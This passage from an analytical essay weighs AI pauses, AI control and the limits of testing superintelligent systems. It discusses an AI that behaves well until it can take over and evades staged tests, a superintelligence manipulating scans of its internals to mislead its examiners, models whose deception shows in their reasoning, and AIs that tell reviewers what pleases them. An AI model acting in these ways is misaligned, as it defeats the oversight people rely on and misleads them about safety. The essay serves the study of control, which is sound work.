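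He thinks developers should probably slow down now and use the time to build the security and institutions they would need to stop later. Carlsmith advises saving a limited pause until AI can do much of the safety research, but the Anthropic study suggests that AI can already do some of it, and Carlsmith also thinks early pauses may make later ones easier. The two proposals conflict only if a pause now would use up the willingness to pause later.

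Christiano's recommendation carries some weight because he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety practices, though he was speaking for himself. Companies have also shown that they can pause work briefly. The pauses that Yampolskiy mentioned in September 2026 lasted a couple of weeks, about a thirteenth of the six months in the table's most favourable case with AI, and they do not show that a company would wait while a rival caught up.

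A company that pauses alone and wants to stay ahead can pause only for as long as its lead, so a three-month lead doesn't allow a six-month pause. An agreement among several companies fails if one of them breaks it. If five companies each had an independent 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all five would comply is only 59 per cent. Inspections or penalties could raise that figure, and a race in which each company expects the others to cheat would lower it. Some developers may also go ahead because they think they would build a superintelligence more safely than their rivals.

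Contained systems might make it easier to restrain AI development even if they never solve alignment. Carlsmith suggests that automated research could produce strong evidence of danger, for example by showing that a popular training method makes models deceptive. Leaders who saw such evidence might agree to a pause they would otherwise reject. But one critic of control worried that good safeguards could prevent the small disasters that would have alarmed people. This is a poor reason to leave an AI uncontained, but a record without incidents could make developers overconfident.

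### Systems nobody can test safely

Even if developers wait and the research looks good to everyone who checks it, they still have to apply it to systems more capable than any they have tested it on. Nobody can safely run the most important test, which would be to give a superintelligence a real chance to take over and see whether it does.

Carlsmith accepts this but doesn't think it makes experiments useless, because people often predict what will happen in situations they haven't observed. For example, before he hands his friend Bob a butcher's knife, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. The example is fair but limited, because people have a long record of what others do with knives and none of what superintelligences do with power.

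Weak AIs may also behave well for reasons that disappear when they become strong. If an AI with acceptable aims and one that is waiting until it can take over would both pass every test while weak, then no number of passes shows which kind an AI is. Researchers can try to tell them apart by staging a fake opportunity to take over, but a more capable AI is more likely to recognise it as a test. They can also look for bad intentions inside the AI, if their tools for doing so still work.

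Those tools may not work on later systems. Bowkis and colleagues write that people often catch misbehaviour in current models easily, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their actions are obviously deceptive. Wentworth imagines a future AI whose reasoning contains the records of an entire simulated society, far more than any human could read. Some of the simulated people would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole was well behaved, so finding such a discussion would be weak evidence of misbehaviour.

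Some evidence suggests that methods carry over between systems. The training methods in Anthropic's study also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. Sonnet 5 also improved an early version of Opus 4.8, which scored 158 on an index of general capability, compared with 156 for Sonnet 5. These are small steps between systems that researchers could test afterwards. They give some support for extending a method by one more small step, but much less for applying it to a system far beyond human ability.

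Proponents therefore hope to proceed by small steps, with each generation helping to check the next. If each check had a 98 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be 82 per cent over ten generations and 67 per cent over twenty. The actual risk could be worse, because a dangerous AI that passed by mistake would help to check its successors.

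A container could help with some of these checks. Carlsmith expects it to be much easier to box a superintelligence if people only examine its internal workings and don't ask it to do anything. They could then study the system itself instead of relying entirely on experiments with weaker ones. But a superintelligence might be able to alter its internal workings to mislead or influence the people examining them. Scans of those workings would then give it another way to affect the world, and its keepers would have to limit or check them as they would its answers.

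Some proponents of control have a nearer goal than a safe superintelligence. One of them, replying to commenters under Wentworth's essay who were skeptical of control, argued that people should aim for trustworthy AIs that can replace every human working on safety but are not superintelligent. This would require fewer steps into the unknown. Greenblatt and Shlegeris had written in 2024 that they expected safeguards alone to fail with wildly superintelligent AIs, because the gap between those AIs and anyone trusted to watch them would be too large.

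AI systems that replaced human researchers would still have to solve the problem of aligning a superintelligence, and might find it as hard as people do. They could still be useful if they reported that the problem was unsolved and people trusted them enough to delay building one. But an AI that had learned to please its reviewers might instead tell them that the method they favoured would work.
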